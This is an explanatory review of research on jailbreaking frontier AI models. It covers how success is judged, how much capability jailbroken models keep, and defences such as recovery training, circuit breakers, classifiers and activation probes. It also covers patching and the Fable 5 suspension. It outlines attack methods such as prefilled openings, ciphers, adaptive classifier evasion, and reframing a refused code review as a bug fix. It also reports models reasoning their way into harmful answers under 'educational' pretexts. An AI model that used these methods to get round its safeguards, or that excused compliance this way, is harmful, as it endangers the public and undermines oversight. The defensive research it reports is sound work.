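The newest results from the UK's AISI, in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), come from tests with the cyber safeguards switched off. Both models broke into a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weaknesses, which was the institute's hardest test of this kind so far. This shows what an attacker could gain from a jailbreak, but not how hard it would be to find one.

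### How the judge changes the score

These studies produce far too many answers for people to read, so other AI models grade most of them. Franco first had one model flag apparent successes, then had a panel of five models from different companies check them, and counted an answer as a jailbreak only if at least four of the five rated it harmful. For the repeated-rewriting attack on Opus 4.8, the panel confirmed 15.5% of the flagged answers, so relying on the first model alone would have given a success rate more than six times as high.

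The panel members disagreed a great deal among themselves. GPT-6 Astra Pro judged 66.5% of the flagged answers harmful, while Gemini 3.8 Flash judged only 20% harmful. The success rates therefore depend heavily on how many judges have to agree:

| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least four | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
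| All five | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 does best under every judging rule. Opus 4.8 looks slightly worse than Fable 5.1 under the loosest rule and much better under the strictest, so their ranking depends partly on which rule is used.

Judges can also misclassify an answer because of how it begins. In a sample of the confirmed jailbreaks that Franco read, about a fifth opened with a refusal or a warning and then supplied the harmful material. One declined to help with emotional abuse, then listed the tactics as things to recognise. An opening that agrees to help can be equally misleading if nothing useful follows.

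FAR.AI's judge mostly made the opposite mistake, missing 23.6% of true jailbreaks. At that rate, a technique that worked on every request would score about 76%, barely above the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak. In biology, the judge missed a third of true jailbreaks, so even a perfect technique would score about 67% on average and fail to qualify.

This may partly explain why random search found no universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Strong techniques produce detailed answers, which the judge probably misses less often, and it did certify ten biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. Both providers' filters also blocked most of the biology requests when the researchers sent them without a jailbreak.

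### Are the harmful answers any good?

A judge can correctly rate an answer as detailed, relevant and harmful even if its instructions wouldn't work. Timm and colleagues had experts review half of their 360 requests, but didn't check whether the models' answers were accurate. They based their checklists of harmful details on answers from a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so an answer could score well by repeating DeepSeek's mistakes, or badly by giving a correct method missing from DeepSeek's answers.

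Testing dangerous instructions in a laboratory would be dangerous too, so researchers use questions with known answers instead. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, made models refuse questions such as maths problems, then jailbroke them and checked whether the answers were right. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of a model's accuracy that it loses:

tax = (accuracy without a jailbreak − accuracy with it) / accuracy without a jailbreak.

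If a model normally answers 80% of the questions correctly but only 60% when jailbroken, the tax is 20/80, or 25%. The highest measured tax was 91%. At that rate, a model that normally solved 90% of the problems would solve about 8% when jailbroken.

The jailbreak tax, meaning the accuracy a model loses when it is jailbroken, varied between attacks and wasn't clearly related to their success rates. A jailbreak could therefore have a high success rate and still produce mostly wrong answers. More capable models didn't lose less accuracy, which suggested that the tax might offer lasting protection.

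Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found by contrast that more capable models lost less of their performance when jailbroken. The Anthropic researchers tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, on Claude models of varying ability, using five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. The average loss, or jailbreak tax, was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, but only 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting.

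Much of this trend came from ciphers, which 19 of the 28 jailbreaks used to disguise the text. Haiku 4.5 couldn't decode some ciphers that Opus 4.5 could, so it often failed before it got to the question. Jailbreaks without ciphers reduced performance very little for every model more capable than Haiku. The 2025 study tested older models, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, and took its attacks from academic papers, so both results may be right for the models and attacks involved.

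Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and used the best result for each jailbreak, which gives a better idea of what a patient attacker could get than a single attempt would. The most worrying attack was Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated, adaptive search for text that gets past a classifier. It got 92% to 100% of a small set of harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's classifiers and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by just 2%.

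Choosing the right answer from a list is easier than guiding someone through months of laboratory work. Jailbreaks reduced performance more on questions that required more reasoning, by an average of 21.8% on the most demanding set and 12.0% on the least. In a preliminary test of a longer agentic task, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%. Jailbreaks may therefore still make models less useful for complex projects, although the trend across models suggests that this protection will shrink.

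The evidence suggests that many of the jailbroken answers from Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are useful, but nobody has measured how much capability those models lose under FAR.AI's jailbreaks. A severity scale proposed in November 2026 by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would make such measurements more important. According to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the scale grades a jailbreak by its scope, its ease of use and how much capability it gives an attacker. An attack success rate doesn't measure that capability gain.

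## Which defences go deeper than refusal?

If refusal depends on a few opening words, or on a signal that a story can weaken, a defender can retrain the model to make its refusals harder to bypass. The alternative is to leave the model unchanged and add separate systems that block what it fails to refuse. Researchers have mostly tested retraining on small open-weight models and separate systems on commercial ones, so the two approaches are hard to compare directly.

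### Teaching a model to change course

Ordinary safety training includes almost no examples of a harmful answer that breaks off partway, which helps to explain why a compliant opening works so well as a jailbreak. Qi and colleagues added such examples, each containing a harmful request, the start of a harmful answer, and then an abrupt refusal.

The researchers further trained the chat version of Llama-2-7B on 256 of these examples. Half the time the refusal came straight after the request, and otherwise it came after 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. To limit side effects, they mixed in harmless requests paired with the model's original answers.

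Retraining cut the attack success rate from 42.1% to 2.8% when five tokens of a harmful answer were prefilled, and from 57.0% to 4.5% when forty were. It also gave some protection against other attacks. Adversarial suffixes succeeded on 19.0% of AdvBench requests, down from 65.6%. The retrained model won 49.5% of comparisons with an older model's answers, slightly down from 51.8% before retraining. Fine-tuning on harmful examples could still make it unsafe.

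Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, combined recovery training with a second objective that makes harmful answers themselves less probable. They wanted to replace direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training that rewards a model for widening the gap between a safe answer and a harmful one. This gap can widen without making refusals any more likely. In DPO, the push towards the safe answer is proportional to

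w = h^β / (s^β + h^β),

where s and h are the factors by which training has so far multiplied the probabilities of the safe and harmful answers, and β is a setting, 0.5 in these experiments. At the start, s and h are both 1, so w is 0.5. Suppose training then cuts the harmful answer's probability to a ten-thousandth of its original value and leaves the safe answer's unchanged. Now w is 0.01/1.01, or about 0.01. Training has almost stopped, although the model is no more likely to refuse than before. In the dual-objective method, the corresponding weight stays at 1.

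A variant of the method gives extra weight to tokens that turn an answer into a refusal, such as "cannot". The table shows attack success rates for Llama-3-8B.

| Training | Prefilled opening | Adversarial suffix | Multi-turn conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7% | 30.7% | 52.1% |
| Recovery examples only | 7.1% | 14.3% | 51.1% |
| Dual objective | 5.5% | 9.3% | 48.9% |
| Dual objective with token weights | 3.4% | 9.3% | 44.7% |

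Recovery examples account for most of the improvement against prefilling. None of the methods in the table helped much against multi-turn attacks, which approach the harmful request gradually. The researchers suggest this is because the training data contained no long conversations, which would be another gap in coverage.

The version with token weights also refused 44.0% of the prompts in XSTest, the over-refusal test, up from 40.9% originally. Some of the "harmful" openings in the training data were too short to contain anything harmful, so the model may have learned to break off harmless answers too.

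### Linking refusal to the recognition of harm

Some jailbreaks leave the harm signal strong but weaken the signal for refusal. Chua and colleagues designed HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling) to make the two signals occur together. For each harmful request, training reduces the loss

max(0, m − a) + max(0, m − b),

where a measures how closely the activations at the end of the request align with the harmfulness direction, b measures how closely those just before the answer align with the refusal direction, and m is a target for both. Suppose m is 0.5 and a request scores 0.6 for harm but only 0.1 for refusal. The loss is 0 + 0.4, so training strengthens the refusal signal and leaves the harm signal alone. For harmless requests the loss is max(0, a) + max(0, b), which penalises either signal for being active.

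HARC applies the same penalties to the first 32 tokens of the answer, because the harm signal sometimes appears only after the model starts writing. Two more loss terms train the model to write refusals to harmful requests and to keep its answers to harmless ones close to the original model's.

This formula raises both signals on harmful requests and lowers both on harmless ones, but it doesn't tie either signal to the other. The model could have learned to do this only for requests like those in training, but the effect spread beyond them. After training, the harm and refusal directions were much more similar in the retrained layers and the layers after them. Persona prompts, which had previously activated only the harm signal, now activated both.

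The researchers then measured attack success on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B:

| Attack | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by another AI model | 47.0% | 6.0% | 74.8% | 14.0% |
| Persuasion | 65.5% | 1.0% | 72.8% | 4.0% |
| Nested fiction | 24.5% | 1.0% | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| Programming task | 35.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% | 34.0% |
| Average | 43.0% | 9.2% | 63.2% | 13.3% |

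Attacks that use programming tasks are the exception because they left both signals near their levels for harmless requests, so HARC had almost nothing to link. HARC did better against these attacks on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, where their success rate fell from 68.8% to 24.2%.

HARC made the models refuse fewer harmless requests, which is unusual for a safety method. On XSTest, over-refusal fell from 10.9% to 3.5% in Llama and from 9.1% to 2.6% in Qwen. On a second test, it rose slightly in Llama, from 7.4% to 8.1%, and fell in Qwen. General abilities hardly changed. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same requests and refusals reduced Llama's average attack success to 15.7% but more than doubled its over-refusal on XSTest, to 23.9%. HARC's benefit therefore came from more than the extra refusal examples.

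A rival method, RepBend, reduced attack success in Qwen further, to 1.9%, but it also made Qwen refuse every harmless prompt in both over-refusal tests.

Chua and colleagues tested HARC only against existing attacks, and an attacker who knew how it worked might be able to suppress both signals at once. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) describes a harder test of a different method, for open-weight reasoning models. The researchers trained small attacking models against each combination of model and defence, and report that their method still reduced attack success.

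### Disrupting the harmful answer

A defender who can't predict every way of disguising a harmful request might still be able to stop the model from answering it. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried this by retraining the model to change the activations that occur during harmful answers.

Training compares the new model with a frozen copy of the original. On harmful text, the loss is the cosine similarity between their activations, or zero if the similarity is negative. On harmless text, the loss is the distance between them. On the graph paper from the first section, suppose harmful text puts the original model's activations at (5, 4). The new model can reduce its loss to zero by moving its own to (−4, 5), which is at right angles to (5, 4) because 5 × (−4) + 4 × 5 = 0. Later layers were trained to work with (5, 4), so they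 cannot continue the harmful answer properly, and the output tends to break down.

The researchers mostly had to train on harmful answers without the requests that prompted them. With the requests included, a model that was good at refusing would never have entered the states they wanted to disrupt.

In their tests, the average success rate of attacks on Llama-3-8B fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, and the rate for prefilling attacks fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. The model's score for general conversation fell only from 8.05 to 8.00. The training data included none of these attacks, so the results seemed to support the idea that a defence aimed at harmful output could work against any prompt.

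Later tests were less encouraging. When Zhao, Cai and colleagues tested the published Llama model, prefilling succeeded 33.8% of the time, about ten times the original figure. Chua and colleagues applied circuit breakers to two other models and found that average attack success fell from 43.0% to 12.0% in Llama-3.1-8B but only from 63.2% to 50.9% in Qwen2.5-7B.

Studies disagree on how well circuit breakers stop multi-turn attacks. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that 54.2% of automated Crescendo attacks succeeded against the circuit-breaker model, only slightly fewer than against the original model. But in Zhao, Cai and colleagues' comparison, circuit breakers protected Llama-3-8B against multi-turn attacks better than any other method, reducing the attacks' success rate from 52.1% to 21.3%. The two studies used different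 requests, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of how often multi-turn attacks succeed in general. Even the lower figure is far above the 3.8% average in the original tests.

Circuit breakers also offer little protection if the attacker can manipulate the model's internal inputs directly. Attacks with this access in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) succeeded every time against both published models. The paper notes that this matters mainly for open-weight models and that other defences share the weakness.

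### Does thinking first help?

A reasoning model can examine a request before it starts to answer, so it may notice that a harmful request is disguised. Developers can encourage this with deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason explicitly about its rules and about which instructions take priority. Timm and colleagues recommend this training, and state that higher reasoning settings generally make models harder to jailbreak, because the model has more chance to notice manipulative framing and a monitor has more text to check. They say this to explain why they tested models at high settings, and give no figures for the effect.

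Yang (2026), in *The Cost of Thinking*, found that models were easier to jailbreak with thinking on in most cases. The study tested four attacks on six small open-weight models and three commercial services (Qwen, Doubao and DeepSeek). One attack, which evolves whole prompts by automated search, succeeded on 22.9% of AdvBench requests with Qwen3-8B when thinking was off and 40.2% when it was on. With DeepSeek's commercial models, the rates were 38.3% and 70.8%. With the commercial Qwen model, however, the rate fell from 38.3% to 29.2% when thinking was on.

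Some of Yang's comparisons are weaker than others. Two of the open-weight models had no option to turn off thinking, so Yang compared them with other models that had different safety training. These pairs showed some of the largest gaps. The AI judges also seem to have read the reasoning as well as the answer, so a model that discussed a harmful method and then refused might have counted as jailbroken.

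About 80% of the harmful responses contained phrases that Yang associated with refusal, which suggested that the models had recognised the harm and answered anyway. But the list included "never" and "is not", which are common in any long text, so the models probably recognised the harm less often than that. About a third of the harmful responses mentioned educational purposes. In those cases, the models may have used their reasoning to find an excuse for answering.

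Yang's remedy was to begin the model's reasoning with a commitment to check whether the request was safe. This cut the attack's success rate on DeepSeek from 70.8% to zero. The remedy exploits the same confusion as Ye and colleagues' forged reasoning, but for defence. Yang tested it only on harmful requests, so it might also make the model refuse many harmless ones.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Smarter, Not Safer* (2025) likewise reports unexpectedly high success rates for a jailbreak aimed at reasoning models, in research with Anthropic, Stanford and the company Martian. It presents this as evidence against the claim that greater capability makes models safer.

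Timm and colleagues could still be right about the leading models of 2026. The length of a model's reasoning probably matters less than what the developer trains that reasoning to do. A model that has learned to reason only by solving maths problems has had no practice at applying a safety policy. In the experiment with three kinds of safety training, Llama and Gemma resisted roleplay attacks much better after learning from written reasoning than after plain imitation. A fair test would run the same attacks on a leading model at several reasoning settings, with its outer classifiers switched off.

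### Classifiers trained from written rules

A classifier can block a harmful answer even after the model has complied. Anthropic builds its classifiers from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, the permitted list includes explaining school chemistry, and the forbidden list includes obtaining restricted chemicals. To cover a new danger, the company can revise the constitution and generate new training data.

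*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works. A helpful-only model writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Other models then translate and paraphrase this material, put it inside known jailbreaks, and invent new attacks. The researchers also add many ordinary requests so that the classifiers learn what to let through. This helps fill the coverage gaps described earlier without people having to write an example of every disguise.

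One classifier checks the request. Another checks the answer as it is generated and estimates after each token whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the system stops the answer.

For the main human test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, but nobody got the prototype to answer all ten forbidden questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One apparent success exploited a software fault that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

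The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A later version raised the refusal rate on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, used 23.7% more compute, and stopped most jailbreaks in automated tests. But the 3,000 hours of human attacks tested the prototype, which was stricter than this more practical version. Anthropic has since reported that participants in a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak.

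### A cheaper system with two stages

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses in the first design. Attackers could scatter a request through harmless material and have the model reassemble it. They could also get the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that checked only the answer. Such tricks often make the model less accurate. One reduced Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another reduced it to 49%.

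The first improvement was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. It made disguised answers easier to recognise but cost 50% more to run. The researchers then put a smaller classifier in front of it to screen all the traffic, and only about a tenth went on to the exchange classifier. Finally, they replaced the smaller classifier with a probe on the protected model's activations.

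The table compares the four systems. A jailbreak counts as "serious" if it got the system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

| System | Computing cost relative to the first | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
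| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The probe needs so little computing because the model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. Anthropic estimates that the whole system uses roughly 1% of the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.

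Training the probe was harder than drawing an arrow between two clusters. Each training conversation had a single label, harmful or harmless, but a harmful conversation can begin innocently. Training every position equally would teach the probe to be suspicious of harmless openings. The researchers therefore averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word wouldn't set it off, and made each position's weight in training proportional to

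e^score.

With scores of −3, 0 and 3 at three positions, the weights are about 0.2%, 4.7% and 95%. The probe therefore learns almost entirely from the position it scores as most harmful, and it can score the opening as harmless without a penalty.

In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The decision on these exchanges depends on a combined score,

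0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

A false alarm from the probe usually only triggers a second check, so Anthropic can make the probe sensitive. Combining the probe with the second classifier also helps because they tend to make different mistakes. If each missed 10% of attacks, both would miss only 1% if their misses were independent, but 10% if they missed the same attacks. However, the second classifier only checks exchanges that the probe flags, so it can't catch attacks that the probe misses.

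Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system. They found one serious jailbreak, after 30 hours, and no universal one. One success is too few to compare the two systems precisely. At the first system's rate, 198,000 independent attempts would produce 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The final system is likely an improvement, but this is not certain, especially since the two systems protected different models.

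People with more skill or better tools may also outperform the participants in such a programme. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the version with two classifiers in sequence, but outside experts found one using automated tools and considerable effort. Boundary Point Jailbreaking also got past Anthropic's classifiers.

False refusals fell by less than Anthropic's summary suggests. The company compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, a drop of 87%. But when Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the first system, it refused 0.073% of traffic, so the like-for-like drop is about a third. Adding the probe raised refusals from 0.036% to 0.050%. The probe's clearest benefit is that it reduces computation enough to make checking every conversation practical.

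All these classifiers covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they do not block requests about fraud or harassment, where the model's own training may be the main safeguard.

### What a probe can catch, and what it can't

A model's refusal depends heavily on what happens around the first few words of its reply, but a probe can keep monitoring until the end. If a roleplay weakens the refusal signal but leaves the harm signal intact, the probe can detect the harm even though the model doesn't refuse. If a disguise hides the harm at first, the harm signal may return while the model is writing, as Chua and colleagues found for prompts that another model had rewritten.

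An attacker also has less control over activations than over text. An attacker can easily ask a model to call a chemical by an innocent name, but the model can't give useful instructions without working out what the chemical does, so some trace of the real meaning should remain in its activations. Anthropic argues, as do Timm and colleagues, that this makes activation monitors harder to fool than filters that read only text. The argument is plausible, but the probe's high score in Cunningham and colleagues' tests came from a fixed set of about 7,000 recorded exchanges, none designed to fool it.

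A probe can also fail if the model represents a programming task as harmless, because the probe may then have nothing to detect. And if the probe's training data links harm with certain phrases, it may learn to detect those phrases instead of harm, as Wang and colleagues' probes did.

*Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that an ordinary typo causes a large shift in the activations at the misspelled word, but the shift fades quickly over the following tokens. A probe that reads only one position can therefore fail even though the model still understands the request. Averaging over many tokens, as Anthropic's probe does, should make a probe less sensitive to isolated typos, though perhaps not to text full of them.

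A probe also can't supply missing context, such as who is asking about a software flaw. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) describes activation probes as "risk detectors, not context adjudicators". Cunningham and colleagues found a similar problem with science requests, where their probe flagged more harmless ones than the separate classifiers did. This is a good reason to use a probe to trigger a second check instead of blocking requests by itself.

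### Monitors in commercial use

By 2026, activation probes had moved from research into commercial products. Google uses them in public versions of Gemini, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). In their work on cyberattacks, Google's researchers found that existing probes trained on short inputs often failed on long ones. They developed new designs to handle long inputs and, like Anthropic, got the best accuracy for the cost by pairing probes with a language model used as a classifier.

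These probes evidently don't protect every route to the model equally well. In July 2026, FAR.AI's researchers still found universal cyber jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro through Google's interface for software developers. The published description refers only to "user-facing" versions, so the probes may not have been running there, but if they were, they didn't prevent these jailbreaks.

OpenAI also checks traffic in two stages, but its first stage looks for a topic, such as biology, while Anthropic's looks for signs of harm. Timm and colleagues recommend also monitoring the model's hidden reasoning. A user can tell a model to encode its answer, but the reasoning may still be in plain language and reveal what the model is doing.

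The two systems that resisted all of FAR.AI's attacks came from companies that had been developing layered defences for over a year. Anthropic introduced its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced similar layers with ChatGPT Agent that July. Anthropic has since added more, including a new classifier for Fable 5 after that model's release. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* concludes from this that other developers could catch up with existing methods. That seems right for the attacks in the test, but the results don't show how much each layer contributed, so a developer can't tell which to copy first.

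### Why open-weight models can't rely on outer layers

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave out any classifier. A business might still include one to protect its customers, but an attacker has no reason to. The same goes for a probe, even though it reads the model's own activations, because someone has to run it and act on the result.

Any remaining protection has to be in the weights, which the person running the model can also change. Chua and colleagues found that about 160 harmful examples were enough to undo HARC. They suggest that HARC is easy to undo because it changes only a small part of what the model computes, which is also why it does so little damage to other abilities. A broader change might last longer but could make the model less useful.

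Some researchers have tried to make safeguards resistant to tampering. Zhao, Cai and colleagues included one such model in their comparison, a version of Llama-3-8B with tamper-resistant training. It gave almost no protection against ordinary jailbreaks. Prefilling succeeded 53.6% of the time, compared with 54.7% for the original model. Its designers built it to protect biological knowledge, so the test was not a fair measure of its main purpose. But the result shows that a safeguard designed to survive fine-tuning may still fail against ordinary jailbreaks.

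## How quickly are jailbreaks patched, and do the patches hold?

When a developer learns of a jailbreak, it can block the exact prompt, block the technique behind the prompt, or try to remove the weakness that makes the technique work. The exact prompt is the easiest to block, because a filter only has to recognise one piece of text, but an attacker can often get past the filter by changing a few words. To block the technique, the developer has to train the model or a classifier on many variations of it. To remove the weakness, the developer would have to make the model refuse harmful requests even in forms nobody has tried yet.

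Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a model to refuse harmful requests phrased in the past tense, and the refusals carried over to new topics. The training therefore blocked the technique, but it may have left the model as vulnerable as before to requests written in verse or translated into another language.

With this difference in mind, Timm and colleagues rewrote public jailbreaks for FAR.AI's leaderboard but kept each one's mechanism. They didn't report how the original prompts performed, so it is unclear how much the rewriting helped.

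### How long known jailbreaks keep working

The best early evidence comes from *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts posted online between December 2022 and December 2023. Five of the prompts had success rates of about 95% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days. OpenAI had that long to block it, although the prompt may not have worked for the whole period.

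Shen and colleagues also found 28 accounts that had kept improving their jailbreak prompts for more than 100 days, so patching one version of a prompt was of limited use against these users.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Companies that run separate classifiers can update them without retraining the model, which should make patching faster. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured how much such a defence can learn from a few examples. In their best method, a language model takes one example of each jailbreak technique and writes many similar prompts, which the researchers use to train a classifier that checks requests. This cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind more than 240-fold, and that of unfamiliar variants more than 15-fold. For example, those factors would reduce a 48% success rate to 0.2% and 3.2% respectively.

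A developer can therefore block a technique quickly once it has seen an example. But the attacks in that test didn't adapt to the new classifier. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, adapting their attacks to each one. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. These rates don't carry over directly to commercial services, because those can ban accounts that keep trying. They do show that a patch can block nearly all known attacks and still fail often against attackers who adapt to it.

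### Old jailbreaks on new models

Some developers don't seem to block even the exact prompt used in a known jailbreak. When FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in spring 2026, the model refused every harmful request that the testers put plainly. They then tried a jailbreak shared on social media for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2. According to *Security Stress Test*, it worked unchanged on every request and took the testers about 15 minutes. Two other attacks took them 45 minutes and two and a half hours, and each succeeded 99.6% of the time. While jailbroken, the model did nearly as well as usual on biology, chemistry and coding tasks.

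FAR.AI presents this as a danger of open-weight models, because a developer can't patch copies that people have already downloaded. But the testers used DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could have added a filter for a prompt that was already public.

SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, made progress with Grok in one subject, biology. Timm and colleagues' expert-built attacks included ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more, and the random search found more for Grok 4.5 overall.

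If SpaceXAI had removed the weakness behind the biology jailbreaks, the other subjects should have improved too, because a story or a false claim of authority can disguise a request about explosives as easily as one about viruses. But the new version was no harder to jailbreak for help with explosives or hacking. A stricter biology filter would explain the pattern, though the company may also have trained the model differently on biology.

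Protection can also disappear between versions. An early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, answered biology requests that its predecessors had refused. To make patches last, developers have to test each new model against the old attacks.

iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report from December, covers a security researcher's complaint that a jailbreak still worked after Anthropic had supposedly fixed it. In July, the researcher and colleagues from a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University described seven ways to jailbreak language models, two of which worked on Claude. The researcher reported both to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". Shortly before Anthropic's stock market flotation, the researcher tried one of them again and found that the same prompts still worked. The researcher also says that Anthropic didn't reply to later messages.

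If this account is right, Anthropic either never blocked the exact prompts or undid the fix with a later change. "Resolved" may also have meant only that the company had closed the report, perhaps because it considered the output low-risk. The evidence is one researcher's word, and someone else could settle whether the prompts still work by retesting them.

### Fable 5 goes offline

The best-documented patch is the one for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released the model to the public on 9 June 2026, and on the same day gave a few trusted partners access to Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts, so it was very important that Fable's safeguards worked.

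Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on the safeguards in the month before the release. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams had also spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

Researchers at Amazon found a narrower jailbreak. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, was the only outside expert to read their report, according to Techzine. She explains, as quoted in Willison (2026), that the researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted some. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they asked it to fix the code. The researchers then turned its output into scripts for testing the fixes,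 which took several manual steps. Anthropic adds that in one case the model wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit a vulnerability.

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

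### Was the jailbreak dangerous?

According to Anthropic, the government's letter cited national security but gave no details, so the public knows the government's reasoning mainly from news reports. People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026) that the concerns centred on "proofs of concept", programs that show how a vulnerability can be exploited. Security teams use these programs to understand and fix flaws, but attackers can also build on them. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76* also attributes the controls to a jailbreak that let Fable search for vulnerabilities, which its safeguards were supposed to prevent.

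Anthropic objected that the vulnerabilities were minor and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It later reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had found the same ones. All eight models it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic argued that the government would stop nearly all new releases if it applied the same standard to every company.

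These tests are good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what else the technique could have obtained. The researchers used known and planted flaws, which can't show whether the technique would have led Fable to undiscovered flaws that other models miss. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, but it had a strong interest in getting its product back on sale. The government had some reason to worry when a small change of wording got past the safeguards on such a capable model, even if the demonstration was harmless.

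Techzine reports that more than 100 security experts asked the government to lift the ban. Moussouris argued that defenders need the best available tools to find and fix bugs before attackers exploit them. Willison said that people use coding models to fix bugs, and that security flaws are the most important bugs to fix.

According to Techzine, Moussouris also said that no jailbreak took place, but Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune that she found the jailbreak easy but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk. It was a jailbreak by the usual definition, because Fable had refused to look for the same flaws when the researchers asked plainly. Anthropic classes it as a minor one that reached only into its classifiers' safety margin. Schneier (2026) was more critical in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, remarking that a restriction meant to prevent cyberattacks had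 lasted only days.

Better safeguards may not have been the only way to resolve the dispute. In mid-June, Willison (2026) quoted a report in which a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that a change of attitude from Anthropic might be enough.

### What the new classifier fixed

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. By then, Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government centre that tests AI models, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

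Anthropic announced the fix 18 days after the controls began. That period also included reviewing Amazon's evidence and talking to the government, so 18 days is an upper limit on how long the classifier took to build after the controls began. Anthropic's timeline doesn't give the date Amazon discovered the jailbreak, so the time from discovery to fix is uncertain.

The 99% figure applies to the specific technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic gave no figure for reworded versions, or for attackers who knew about the new classifier and tried to get around it. FAR.AI attacked Fable 5 about two weeks after its return and found no universal jailbreak, but that is a poor test of this patch because FAR.AI was looking for techniques that worked on most requests in a subject, and Amazon's was much narrower.

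Requests that the classifier blocks still go to Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says is one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. So for the case in Amazon's report, the patch may have changed which model answers more than what a user can obtain. The patch would matter more if the same technique could also have uncovered vulnerabilities that only Fable can find.

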